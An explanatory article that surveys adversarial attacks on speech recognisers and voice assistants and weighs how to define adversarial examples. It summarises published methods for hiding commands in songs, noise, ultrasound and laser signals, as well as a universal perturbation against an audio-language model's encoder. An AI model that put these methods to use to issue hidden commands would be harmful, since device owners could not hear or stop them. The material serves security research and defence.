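# What counts as an adversarial example in speech recognition

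## How a voice assistant hears, and five signals that can trigger it

An adversarial example is an input that causes a machine-learning system to make a mistake, usually because somebody designed it to. Most of the research concerns images. In the textbook case, someone alters a few pixels of a photograph, and the classifier names a different object even though the picture looks the same to a person. Under the usual definition, an altered copy of an ordinary input (the original) is adversarial if the change is small and the machine's answer is wrong.

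Some noises that mean nothing to most people will make a phone switch off its radios, and a few of the signals that do this are inaudible. Many of these signals are not altered copies of any recording, so there is no change to measure. Whether they count as adversarial examples depends on how the term is defined, and judging that requires some knowledge of how a device gets from a sound to an action. The device's speech recogniser turns recorded sound into text, and its voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, acts on the commands in that text.

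### From air pressure to airplane mode

Suppose someone says "turn on airplane mode" to a phone. A stranger who triggers this command cuts the owner off from all wireless communication. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues played this phrase and two others to smartphones in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016).

The phrase reaches the phone as rapid changes in air pressure. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes the hardware that receives them. Inside the tiny microphones that phones use, a thin membrane sits next to a fixed plate with holes in it, and the pair holds a nearly constant electric charge. Pressure bends the membrane, which changes the capacitance and produces a small alternating voltage. An amplifier increases this voltage, and a low-pass filter then removes whatever lies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. Because the filter comes after the microphone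 and amplifier, it can remove ultrasound but not an audible-range signal that those two components have already produced from ultrasound.

Next, a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals, typically 44,100 times a second, and stores each measurement as a whole number, called a sample. Recording a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so the highest frequency a recording can hold is half its sampling rate. Speech software often uses 16,000 samples a second, which can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz.

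Software does the rest. It first drops frequencies outside the range of the voice and discards stretches with too little energy. Carlini and colleagues call this filtering rudimentary, since any sound with suitable frequencies and enough energy gets through, whether or not it is speech. The software then cuts the samples into short overlapping frames, commonly 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, because speech hardly changes over so short a time. It reduces each frame to a list of numbers, the spectral features. An acoustic model estimates which speech sounds would produce those features, and a decoder picks the most probable words. Finally, the assistant matches the text against the commands it accepts and switches off the radios. The four words of text it acts on contain no information about the voice, or about whether there was one.

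### What the spectral features leave out

For a long time, almost every recogniser used the same features, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). They roughly describe the shape of a frame's spectrum, meaning how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. CMU Sphinx, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and colleagues attacked, computes them as follows.

Each frame holds 410 samples. A Fourier transform works out how much of each frequency the frame contains and returns 257 values. A bank of filters adds these up into 40 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, because human hearing separates low tones better than high ones. The bands follow the mel scale, which the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives as m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700) for a frequency f in hertz. On that scale the step from 100 to 200 Hz is about 133 mels and the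 step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz only about 24. The software takes the logarithm of each band's energy, since loudness also grows roughly logarithmically. A last transform, the discrete cosine transform, describes the 40 values as a sum of curves, from broad to fine, and Sphinx keeps the first 13. The whole calculation fits on one line:

MFCC(x) = C log(B ‖Ax‖²)

Here x is the frame, A is the Fourier step, B is the mel filters and C is the final transform. The squaring and the logarithm apply to each value separately. Sphinx then subtracts a running average, which evens out changes in volume. It also appends the rate at which each of the 13 numbers changes over time and the rate at which that rate changes, giving 39 numbers per frame.

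Reducing 410 numbers to 13 gives many different waveforms the same features. The squaring discards phase, the relative timing of the component waves. Keeping only the broad curves discards the fine ripple in the spectrum, where pitch shows up because vibrating vocal folds produce a tone together with its multiples. Discarding pitch makes sense because the shape of the mouth and throat identifies a vowel at any pitch.

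People, though, do use pitch. In English, a rise at the end of a sentence can turn a statement into a question. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, lists pitch among the cues that help a listener follow one voice among several, along with sight, context, memory and the difference between what each ear hears. A sound can therefore lose much of what a person relies on while keeping most of what the recogniser uses.

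The 13 MFCCs don't discard pitch entirely, though they retain much less of it than a listener hears. *Revisiting MFCCs*, a 2025 study, tested whether the coefficients are statistically independent of pitch, energy and voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate), and found independence implausible for all three.

### From hidden Markov models to audio-language models

Sphinx belongs to a generation of recognisers built from separate parts. For each portion of a phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words, like the "t" in "two"), it stores a Gaussian mixture, a set of eight bell-shaped clusters that describe where the 39 numbers usually fall. The closer a new frame is to one of these clusters, the more likely it is to belong to that portion. A hidden Markov model then restricts the order of the portions. Each phoneme has a beginning, a middle and an end, and any of these can repeat to fit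 slow or fast speech. A dictionary lists the phonemes in each word. The decoder searches this network for the most likely path, keeping about 100 candidates during the search.

According to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, this design dominated by the 1990s, but by 2012 systems that replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks had overtaken it. Most recognisers today are end-to-end, meaning that one trained network converts features into letters or word fragments without a hand-made dictionary. In OpenAI's Whisper, for example, an encoder turns the features into internal representations of the sound, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece. The main alternative, connectionist temporal classification, assigns a character or a blank to every time step and merges the repeats. It is somewhat less accurate but can more easily produce text while the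 speaker is still talking. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets. Conformer encoders paired with transformer decoders, the kind of network behind chatbots, had the best average error rates, while connectionist temporal classification was faster.

A newer design attaches the audio encoder to a complete language model. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which an encoder condenses the sound to one vector for every 80 milliseconds, and a connecting layer passes these vectors to a general-purpose language model, which produces the text. Such systems can take written instructions as well as sound. *Towards Effective and Efficient Non-autoregressive decoders for Conformer and LLM-based ASR* (2025) reports that placing a short prompt such as "THE SPEECH IS:" before the audio was crucial to the accuracy of one such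 recogniser.

These changes affect how far older attack results apply to newer recognisers. Whisper and Qwen3-ASR both take in mel-band energies, typically 80 or 128 per frame, and skip the last step, which cut Sphinx's 40 bands to 13 coefficients. This preserves more detail, so sounds that exploit gaps in a 2016 recogniser may not work on one from 2026. Newer recognisers still have gaps. Jurafsky and Martin put the share of wrong words, around 2023–24, at 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones. These errors occur without any attack, so anyone defining adversarial examples has to decide how to treat them.

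### Wake words, and who may give orders

Zhang and colleagues divide a voice assistant's operation into two phases. In the activation phase, the device waits for a button press or a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In the recognition phase, it transcribes what follows. As of 2017, Amazon's Echo accepted its wake word from anyone who spoke clearly and loudly enough. With Apple's Siri, the owner recorded the phrase beforehand, and the device accepted it only in that voice. Once activated, assistants typically accepted commands from any speaker.

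So a speaker needed at most the wake word to give the device commands. When a device does check the speaker's voice, it uses another machine-learning system. Abdullah and colleagues point out that speaker identification uses nearly the same processing steps as speech recognition and differs mainly at the end, where it outputs a person's identity instead of text. Carlini and colleagues describe voice as a broadcast channel, open to anyone who can make a sound near the device. The sound can come from a loudspeaker at a public event or the soundtrack of a popular video.

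Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the recogniser, including the numbers inside its model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit sounds and observe the transcripts. The difference matters more for audio than for images, because an image made to fool one model often fools another. Abdullah and colleagues trained pairs of speech recognisers on the same data with the same settings and starting values, and found that inputs optimised step by step against one of a pair almost never worked on the other. Attacks on feature extraction depend less on the particular model. These results date from 2020, before audio-language models became common.

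Some attacks work only when the attacker feeds the recogniser a sound file, while others work over the air, through a loudspeaker and a microphone, which is much harder to achieve. Carlini and colleagues found that Sphinx transcribed some of their commands correctly from a file but not after a loudspeaker had played them, partly because the waveforms contained spikes too abrupt for the speaker's membrane to follow.

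### Measuring a sound and a change to it

The difference between two powers in decibels is ten times the base-ten logarithm of their ratio, so ten times the power is 10 decibels more, a hundred times is 20 more, and double is about 3 more. The level of a single sound is measured relative to the faintest sound people can hear. Perceived loudness grows more slowly than intensity. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound needs eight times the intensity, or about 9 decibels more, to seem twice as loud.

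The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is the level of the wanted sound minus the level of everything else. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the commands reached the phones at 88 decibels against background noise of 73. That is a ratio of 15 decibels, so the commands had about 32 times the power of the noise. When the ratio fell below 5 decibels, or the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, the phones stopped recognising speech.

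For a change to a recording, researchers often use a norm, a single number for the size of the difference between two waveforms. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L-infinity norm is the largest difference at any one sample. Take an original with only four samples, (100, −200, 300, −100), and three ways of altering it:

| Amount added to each sample | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
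|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 6, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 8 | 4 |
| (−200, 400, −600, 200) | about 775 | 600 |

Which of the first two changes is larger depends on the norm. A limit of 7 on the L2 norm would allow the single jump of 6 but exclude the change spread over all four samples, while a limit of 5 on the L-infinity norm would allow only the spread-out change. Both changes are slight in decibels, about 36 and 34 dB below the original.

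In the last row, every sample has its sign flipped. This is a very large change by either norm, but it leaves the MFCCs unchanged because the formula squares the Fourier values, and a listener would struggle to notice it. A norm measures the distance between waveforms, which is only loosely related to how a person or a recogniser interprets them. Computing that distance also requires two waveforms, and some signals have no obvious second waveform to compare against.

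### Five signals

Each of these signals can lead a recogniser to report "turn on airplane mode":

- A loudspeaker near the phone plays a recording of someone plainly speaking the command.
- A song contains a faint addition that listeners miss or take for part of the music, and that the recogniser transcribes as the command.
- A garbled noise, which most people hear as static or distortion, produces the same transcript.
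- An ultrasonic signal, too high for anyone to hear, carries the command to the microphone, where the circuitry itself converts it into the audible range.
- A laser beam, its brightness varying with the waveform of the spoken command, strikes the microphone, which responds as if to sound.

All five signals produce the same transcript and the same harm to the owner, but they have little else in common. The song has an obvious original, which is the same song without the addition, while the garbled noise has no original. Anyone in the room would understand the plain recording, but nobody would hear the ultrasound or the laser. Can one definition of an adversarial example cover all five, or do some of them need a different name?

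## Adversarial examples as small changes to an original sound

The song with a faint addition is the closest of the five signals to what most researchers mean by an adversarial example. Nobody disputes what a recogniser should report for the original song, so if a small change makes the recogniser report "turn on airplane mode", the recogniser has made an error. A similarity definition generalises this case by counting an input as adversarial only if it is close to an original that the recogniser handles correctly.

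### The definition and its origin in image research

Write f for the recogniser, x for the original waveform and y for its correct transcript, so that f(x) = y. Let δ be a list of numbers, one to add to each sample of x, and let ε be a limit chosen in advance. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

The bars denote a norm, most often the L-infinity norm, and a δ that meets the first condition is called a norm-bounded perturbation. This version is untargeted because any wrong transcript satisfies the second condition. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a transcript t beforehand, and the second condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) focus on targeted attacks because a misspelling, such as "sentense" for "sentence", is of little use to an attacker.

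Abdullah and colleagues credit the formulation to Szegedy and colleagues, whose *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) dealt with image classifiers. Some of the changes in that work were invisible to any viewer because they were too small to alter the 8-bit brightness values that an ordinary image file stores (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2019).

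Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that tiny changes can fool a neural network because it responds almost linearly to them, so their effects add up. If a slight adjustment to each of the 16,000 samples in a second of speech moves the network's score by a thousandth in the wrong direction, all the adjustments together move it by 16. The L-infinity norm of the whole change, which is the largest change to any one sample, stays tiny.

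Their attack, which follows from this explanation, takes one step, moving every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the error. When Carlini and Wagner tried the single step on speech, they could cause errors but could not make the recogniser output a phrase they had chosen. They attributed this to the recogniser's feature extraction and many layers, which make its output far from linear.

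### What the original contributes

The main advantage of this definition is that it lets researchers reuse existing transcripts. Speech datasets come with transcripts, and if δ is too small to change what a listener would write down, the transcript of x is still correct for x + δ, so nobody has to listen again. Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 pairs of recordings and target phrases and counted a success only when the output matched the target exactly, which a computer can check without human help.

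A fixed limit, ε, also lets researchers compare success rates between two attacks on the same recogniser, or between two recognisers under the same attack.

Limiting the size of the change also makes it possible to prove that a system resists attack. Suppose a system's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the nearest rival by a margin m, and the margin can shrink by at most L for each unit of ‖δ‖. Then no change with a norm below m/L can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Such a guarantee, called a certificate, requires an exact description of the inputs it covers, such as "everything within ε of x" rather than "everything that sounds like this song."

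These benefits depend on the assumption that no change within ε alters the right answer. This is reasonable for speech when ε is small, since a faint hiss doesn't turn one sentence into another. The condition f(x) = y is harder to apply to speech than to images, because a transcript can be wrong in one word out of twenty. Lingvo, the recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked, got 4.5% of words wrong on their 1,000 unaltered recordings but transcribed only 58.6% of the sentences without a mistake. A strict reading of the definition would exclude the other 41% as originals.

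### Steering the transcript

Carlini and Wagner made a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, a recogniser whose code and parameters Mozilla had published. Training adjusts such a network's parameters step by step so that its output moves towards the right answer. The attack uses the same calculus to adjust the samples of the recording instead, leaving the network unchanged.

Each step needs a loss, which measures how far the output is from the target. DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification, so for each of 50 frames a second it gives a probability to every character and to a blank. Many sequences of characters and blanks reduce to the same phrase when the software merges repeats and then drops blanks. For example, the sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it. The loss ℓ is the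 negative logarithm of the target phrase's probability, so it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one.

Minimising the loss alone would produce the right transcript from a very noisy recording, so the attack adds a penalty on loudness:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the level of δ below a ceiling τ

The constant c sets how much extra noise the attacker accepts for a better transcript. Each time the search finds a solution, the attacker lowers the limit on noise and searches again, until no solution remains.

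The method succeeded for all 1,000 pairs. On average, the peak of δ was 31 decibels below the peak of the original, or about a thirty-fifth of its height. Each extra character in the target required a change about 0.1 decibels louder. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech took a louder change, at 20 decibels below the original. Making it transcribe speech as silence was easiest, with changes more than 45 decibels below the original. The definition already covers the music clips, since the correct transcript of a passage without words is empty.

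However, adding a little random noise to these recordings removed the target phrase from the transcript, even though the same noise was too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that withstood such noise by letting δ be about 10 decibels louder, and examples that withstood MP3 compression by letting it be about 15 decibels louder. None of their examples worked when played through a speaker and picked up by a microphone.

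### From sound files to rooms

A loudspeaker adds noise, the walls reflect faint and delayed copies of the sound, and the microphone records the mixture. An attacker who doesn't know the room can optimise δ for many possible rooms at once. The attack minimises the average of ℓ(r(x + δ), t) over a large collection of rooms, where r(x + δ) is the altered recording as the microphone would pick it up in room r.

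According to Qin and colleagues, the audio in Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) worked over the air for phrases of two or three words, though in one case the change was larger than the original sound. Qin and colleagues attempted whole sentences, but only in simulated rooms. Their recordings, optimised over 1,000 simulated rooms, succeeded about 63% of the time in 100 new ones, while Carlini and Wagner's method never succeeded in simulated rooms. The 63% rate is better than it looks, because Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly in the same rooms.

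Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, started from songs because people play them everywhere and radio stations or video sites can spread them. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser with a neural acoustic model. They ran a spoken command through it and noted which speech sounds the model output, frame by frame. Then they altered the song until the model output the same sequence, while limiting how much any one sample could change. To help the attack work over loudspeakers, they added random noise during the optimisation.

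They hid 12 commands in 26 songs, and Kaldi transcribed every command correctly when given the songs as files. They also tested two of the commands over the air, playing the songs through each of three loudspeakers and recording them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away. From these recordings, Kaldi got between 60% and 96% of the commands' words right, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. One of the commands was to call a nine-digit number, so a single wrong digit would send the call to a different number.

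The over-the-air version changes the song much more than the files do. In the files, the signal-to-noise ratio (with the song as signal and the change as noise) was between 14 and 18.6 decibels, so the change had at most 4% of the song's power. In the over-the-air version, the ratio was below 2 decibels, and the change had about 70% of the song's power. Yuan and colleagues describe this change as slightly bigger, but about 65% of their listeners, recruited from a panel of 204 people, heard something abnormal in these songs, compared with 15 to 28% for the files. Most of those who heard noise attributed it to the loudspeaker or the radio, and nobody made out a word of either command.

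Under the similarity definition, a limit strict enough to keep the change slight would exclude the songs that work when played in a room. Yet an attacker loses little if people hear noise, as long as they don't hear a command. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) have criticised norm limits more broadly for being stricter than any limit a real attacker faces.

### Does an attack on one recogniser work on another?

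The makers of commercial assistants don't publish their models, so attackers can't use white-box attacks on them. A well-known workaround for image models is to train a substitute model to imitate the target, make adversarial examples for the substitute, and try them on the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, cite earlier work in which 800 queries to commercial image services were enough for over 90% of such examples to transfer. When they applied the same technique to Google's speech service, 25% of the examples transferred after about 5,100 queries.

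In the survey by Abdullah and colleagues from the same year, adversarial examples made for one model almost always failed on another, even when the two models were nearly identical. The attack has to get every word of a sentence right, and each word depends on how the model processes the surrounding frames, so small differences between models can make it fail at many points.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found a black-box attack that worked on commercial devices. They trained their substitute only on synthetic recordings of the commands they wanted, varied in speed and other ways, and the service's transcripts of those recordings. This took about 1,500 queries per service. They then optimised each song against the substitute and Kaldi together. The substitute roughly imitated the target, while Kaldi was unrelated to the target but much more capable than the substitute. Audio that fooled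 both was more likely to fool a third system.

For 98% of their commands, at least one recording worked on the matching device (Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo or Microsoft Cortana). Some also worked on Apple's Siri, which had no public transcription service to query. The test was lenient, since a recording counted as working if the device carried out the command twice in up to 30 plays. That may be enough for an attacker who can play a song many times. None of the listeners in their survey could identify a command after hearing a recording once.

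As the survey found, an attack tuned to one recogniser seldom happens to work on another, but an attacker who prepares for transfer can sometimes achieve it. *CommanderSong* had already reported mixed results. Its commands "open the door" and "good night" worked on both products from the Chinese company iFLYTEK in every trial. "Airplane mode on" had a 66% success rate with one of the products and never worked with the other, and none of the songs that Yuan and colleagues tried worked on DeepSpeech.

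### Newer recognisers and audio-language models

All of these systems are now old. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from raw waveforms and ends in connectionist temporal classification. The attack is untargeted and designed for live speech. A language model predicts the coming words from the first second or more of an utterance, and the attacker plays a three-second noise designed to disrupt their recognition. Noise with 1% of the speech's power raised the share of wrong words from 2% to 35.6%.

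That figure applies only if the noise is ready at once, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. When Xie and colleagues allowed for a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, depending on how much speech the system had heard first. Their comparison with a conventional attack also needs some caution, because that attack did worse, at 17%, despite having access to the whole recording. Extra information can't hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the conventional attack was probably weaker than it could have been.

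The same noises partly worked on HuBERT, a recogniser of similar design, raising its error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%, but they had almost no effect on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that Whisper uses context when it writes the transcript, was trained on much more transcribed data, and takes mel-band input. Because the models differ in all these respects, the experiment can't show which one matters.

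It also doesn't show that Whisper is hard to attack directly. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) targeted Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that uses the encoder from a larger version of Whisper. They made a synthetic recording of a command and noted the vectors the encoder produced for it. Without using the language model's internal numbers, they then searched for a single δ, with an L-infinity norm of at most 0.02, that would push the vectors for almost any recording towards those of the command.

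The δ for "Unlock the door" made Qwen2-Audio output exactly those words for 92.6% of recordings, averaged over three speech datasets not used to make it. The δ for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" succeeded for 72.8%, counting variant spellings such as "quinn". Random noise under the same limit never succeeded. Ziv and colleagues added δ to sound files, so their results don't show how well it would work when played in a room. They cite Sadasivan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported over-the-air attacks on audio-language models using optimised background noise.

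An audio-language model can respond to the same recording in many acceptable ways, so the definition has no single correct y. The targeted version does not need one, because it only requires checking that the output equals t and that t was not a reasonable response to the original recording.

On the evidence up to 2026, the survey's conclusion still holds for targeted attacks optimised against one complete recogniser, though untargeted errors can carry over between similar designs. The result on Qwen2-Audio also suggests that transfer may matter less than before, because many products now include the same public encoder, so an attacker already has part of the target. Ziv and colleagues tested only one such product, so it is not yet clear how well a δ made for one would work on others with the same encoder.

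### Replacing the norm with a hearing threshold

A change with a small norm can still be audible. Carlini and Wagner's method spreads a low level of noise evenly over the recording. Nobody notices it under a loud vowel, but nothing covers it in the pause between two words. Qin and colleagues played single recordings to people and asked whether they heard any noise. The answer was yes 19% of the time for the untouched originals and 66% of the time for recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's method.

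Hearing research offers a better guide to what people will miss. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. For instance, a 1 kHz tone at 60 decibels raises the hearing threshold for other tones near 1 kHz. At frequencies further away, the threshold returns to its value in silence. MP3 compression uses these thresholds to determine which parts of a recording can be discarded, and an attacker can use them to choose where to add sound.

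Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, calculated the hearing threshold for every moment and frequency of an original recording. They then scaled each optimisation step so that most of the change went where the threshold allowed it. They also looked for the parts of the recording that best matched the sounds of the target phrase. In one example, Kaldi transcribed an altered recording of a newspaper sentence about a Disney building project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

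The headline success rate of 98% was measured with changes allowed to exceed the thresholds by up to 40 decibels. Without that allowance, at least 91% of attempts still succeeded, though they took longer. In a soundproof room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. They got 12.6% of words wrong for both original and altered recordings, and none of them detected the hidden text. When 27 listeners compared the versions, they usually rated the original higher, but clearly preferred changes made with the thresholds to changes made without them.

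Qin and colleagues went further and dropped the norm limit altogether. They began with a small norm-bounded perturbation that already produced the target, then removed the bound and minimised

ℓ(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the change at frequency k, and θ(k) is the level below which the original sound masks it. Only energy above that threshold adds to the penalty, and α sets the penalty's weight.

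All 1,000 of their recordings produced the target sentence. Listeners reported noise in 23% of answers, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 19% for originals. They judged an original and its altered copy identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file and 24% for an original and Carlini and Wagner's altered version. This advantage mostly disappeared when the attack also had to work in a simulated room. Listeners then reported noise in 83% of answers, against 6% for originals in the same test. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also combines the two goals, using randomly sampled room echoes and a more detailed model of masking.

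Researchers still use the older measures. Xie and colleagues write that norms are a poor measure of audibility and adopt the signal-to-noise ratio instead. But requiring a ratio of at least 20 decibels is the same as requiring that the L2 norm of δ be at most a tenth of the L2 norm of x. Schönherr and colleagues also used the ratio to compare their attack with *CommanderSong* (up to 21.8 decibels against 15.3), while noting that it doesn't measure what people perceive.

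### A delayed tone

A norm can also go wrong in the other direction, as the four samples with flipped signs showed. A short delay can have the same effect. Take a steady tone of 1 kHz, sampled 16,000 times a second, so that each cycle takes 16 samples. Now delay it by 8 samples, or half a cycle. Every peak falls where there used to be a trough:

x′(n) = sin(2π(n − 8)/16) = −sin(2πn/16) = −x(n)

The delayed tone is x′ = −x, so the change is δ = x′ − x = −2x, and its L2 norm is twice that of the original tone. This puts the change 6 dB above the original, whereas Carlini and Wagner's average change was 31 dB below. Any ε large enough to allow the delayed tone would also allow replacing the tone with silence, since δ would then be −x, with a norm half as large.

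But the delay lasts half a millisecond, and the tone sounds the same. Sound travels about 17 centimetres in that time, so moving the loudspeaker that much further from the listener changes the waveform in the same way, apart from a slight loss of volume. The delay also makes no difference to recognisers that discard phase.

Masking doesn't solve this problem, because Qin and colleagues' penalty treats δ as an extra sound playing alongside the original. The delay therefore counts as adding a 1 kHz tone 6 decibels stronger than the one meant to mask it, which makes the change plainly audible by that measure. If a distance compared only the strength of each frequency in the two recordings and ignored phase, it would be zero between the original and delayed tones. Computed over a whole recording, though, it would also be zero between a sentence and the same sentence played backwards.

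## Adversarial examples as inputs that people and machines recognise differently

The distance between two waveforms is a poor guide to how much a spoken command could harm a phone's owner. If a stranger in an elevator says "turn on airplane mode", the owner hears the command and can turn it off again. If the elevator's loudspeaker plays a garbled noise that the phone transcribes as the same command, the owner assumes the loudspeaker is faulty and does nothing.

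In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues use an elevator attack like this one to explain why it matters whether the owner can understand the command. If an assistant obeys anyone who speaks, its owner can still hear a stranger's command and react. The owner loses that safeguard when only the machine understands the sound. The sound need not be quiet. Vaidya and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would ignore it, since odd electronic noises are common even in quiet offices.

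A disagreement definition compares a listener's answer with the recogniser's. If the two differ, the input is adversarial, however near or far it is from any other recording. A delayed tone counts as harmless because it sounds the same to everyone. The title of *Cocaine Noodles* is an example of an adversarial input. When people said those two words, Google's assistant often transcribed them as its wake phrase, "OK Google", and the phone woke up. There was no change to measure because nobody had altered a recording.

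### Adding an oracle

The similarity definition also relies on human judgement, but only indirectly, because it reuses the transcript of the original audio. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly describe training on altered images as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, include the labeller in their definition of an adversarial example. They call this labeller the oracle, meaning whatever process generates the right answers for a task, and assume it makes no mistakes. For images the oracle is usually a group of people, but for other tasks it can be a machine, such as a virtual computer that opens a suspicious PDF file and checks whether the file does any harm.

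Write f for the classifier and o for the oracle. Wang and colleagues split the oracle's work into two steps. The first, g, extracts the features that matter for the task, and the second makes a simple decision based on them. Someone reading a handwritten zero, for instance, pays no attention to the background pixels. An input x′ is then adversarial if there is an original x such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), o(x′) = o(x) and d(g(x), g(x′)) < ε

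where d measures distance between the oracle's features, not between raw inputs. This deals with the delayed tone, since a listener's features for the two tones would be almost identical.

One of their theorems implies that using a single unnecessary feature, one that the oracle does not use, can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Hidden voice commands exploit the opposite mismatch by keeping the features that the recogniser uses and removing those that people need. The definition doesn't cover these commands, because it still describes an adversarial example relative to an original input.

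### Removing the original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the requirement that an adversarial example resemble an existing input. They point out that someone who wants to fool a self-driving car could put stickers on a stop sign, but could also make a new sign with a different font and size. The new sign doesn't have to resemble any particular old one, as long as people see a stop sign and the car does not.

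In their notation the oracle answers only for inputs in a domain O. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O with

o(x) ≠ f(x)

They define the older kind, the perturbation-based example, as any x in O that lies within ε of some test image x′ for which

f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

In a perturbation-based example, the machine labels x′ correctly and people give x the same label as x′, but the machine gives x a different label. This means that people and the machine label x differently, o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the only condition for an unrestricted example. Every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one. A misread image that is further than ε from every test image is unrestricted but not perturbation-based.

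The proof requires that people recognise the original and changed inputs as the same, or o(x′) = o(x). Song and colleagues include this condition in their definition, but the common definition only assumes it. If a small change alters the right answer and the machine gives the new right answer, the result still meets the common definition, even though people and the machine agree.

Song and colleagues trained a generative model to produce images of a chosen digit, then searched its output for images that a classifier got wrong. Five paid raters labelled each image, and the majority decided. One of the classifiers had a certificate guaranteeing that changes up to a fixed size could alter its answer for at most 5.8% of images. The raters confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the new images that this classifier misread. The certificate remained valid because it covered only small changes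 to existing images.

This freedom means that people have to label every input. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They too used a generative model to produce a particular digit, and raters saw that digit in about 80% of the images from an untargeted attack on a certified classifier. The classifier may not have been wrong about the rest.

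Dunn and colleagues also widened the domain O to include anything with a recognisable class, whereas Song and colleagues limited it to images that look realistic to people. The difference would matter for speech because listeners may have no trouble understanding a crude robotic voice, even though it doesn't sound like a person. If a recogniser gets the voice's words wrong, the error counts only under the wider domain.

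*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) narrowed the domain in another way, by proposing a contest in which attackers submit any image they like and a model must answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. An attack succeeds only if every human judge agrees on what the image shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. Images that the judges find ambiguous are invalid.

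The model can always safely abstain on an attacker's image, but it may abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary images. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that mishears the recipient's name in a request to send a private message. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask the user. Asking would also help against a hidden voice command, because a phone that responds to static with "Did you want airplane mode?" alerts its owner.

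None of these conditions depends on an attacker's intentions, and Song and colleagues' version doesn't require an attacker at all. Applied strictly to speech, their version makes every mistranscribed sentence an unrestricted adversarial example, including ordinary conversation mistranscribed because of background noise.

### A noise with no right answer

The phone reports a command where people hear only garbled noise, but a disagreement definition doesn't fit this case, because o(x) ≠ f(x) compares two answers and listeners have no transcript to offer. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the noise is outside O and so can't be an adversarial example. Their raters could choose "N/A" for images that were not legitimate or belonged to no class, and an image that most raters rejected counted as a failed attack. Widening the domain, as Dunn and colleagues did, still doesn't include the noise,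 because it has no recognisable class. Brown and colleagues' judges would have to call it invalid.

This exclusion makes sense in image research because a digit classifier has to choose one of ten digits. All ten are wrong for an image of static, so any attacker could claim success with such an image. A speech recogniser, however, can return an empty transcript, which is the right answer for a noise without words.

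Carlini and colleagues had already described hidden voice commands in a way that avoids the problem. They define a set A of acceptable inputs, and the attacker looks for

x in A such that f(x) = y

where y is the text of the command and A contains the sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. This needs neither an original nor a human transcript. People only have to judge whether x is speech, and the disagreement follows from their saying no. If O contains the sounds that people can transcribe, A lies entirely outside it. The two approaches therefore cover different attacks. "Cocaine noodles" is in O and not in A, and so is a song with clear lyrics and a hidden command.

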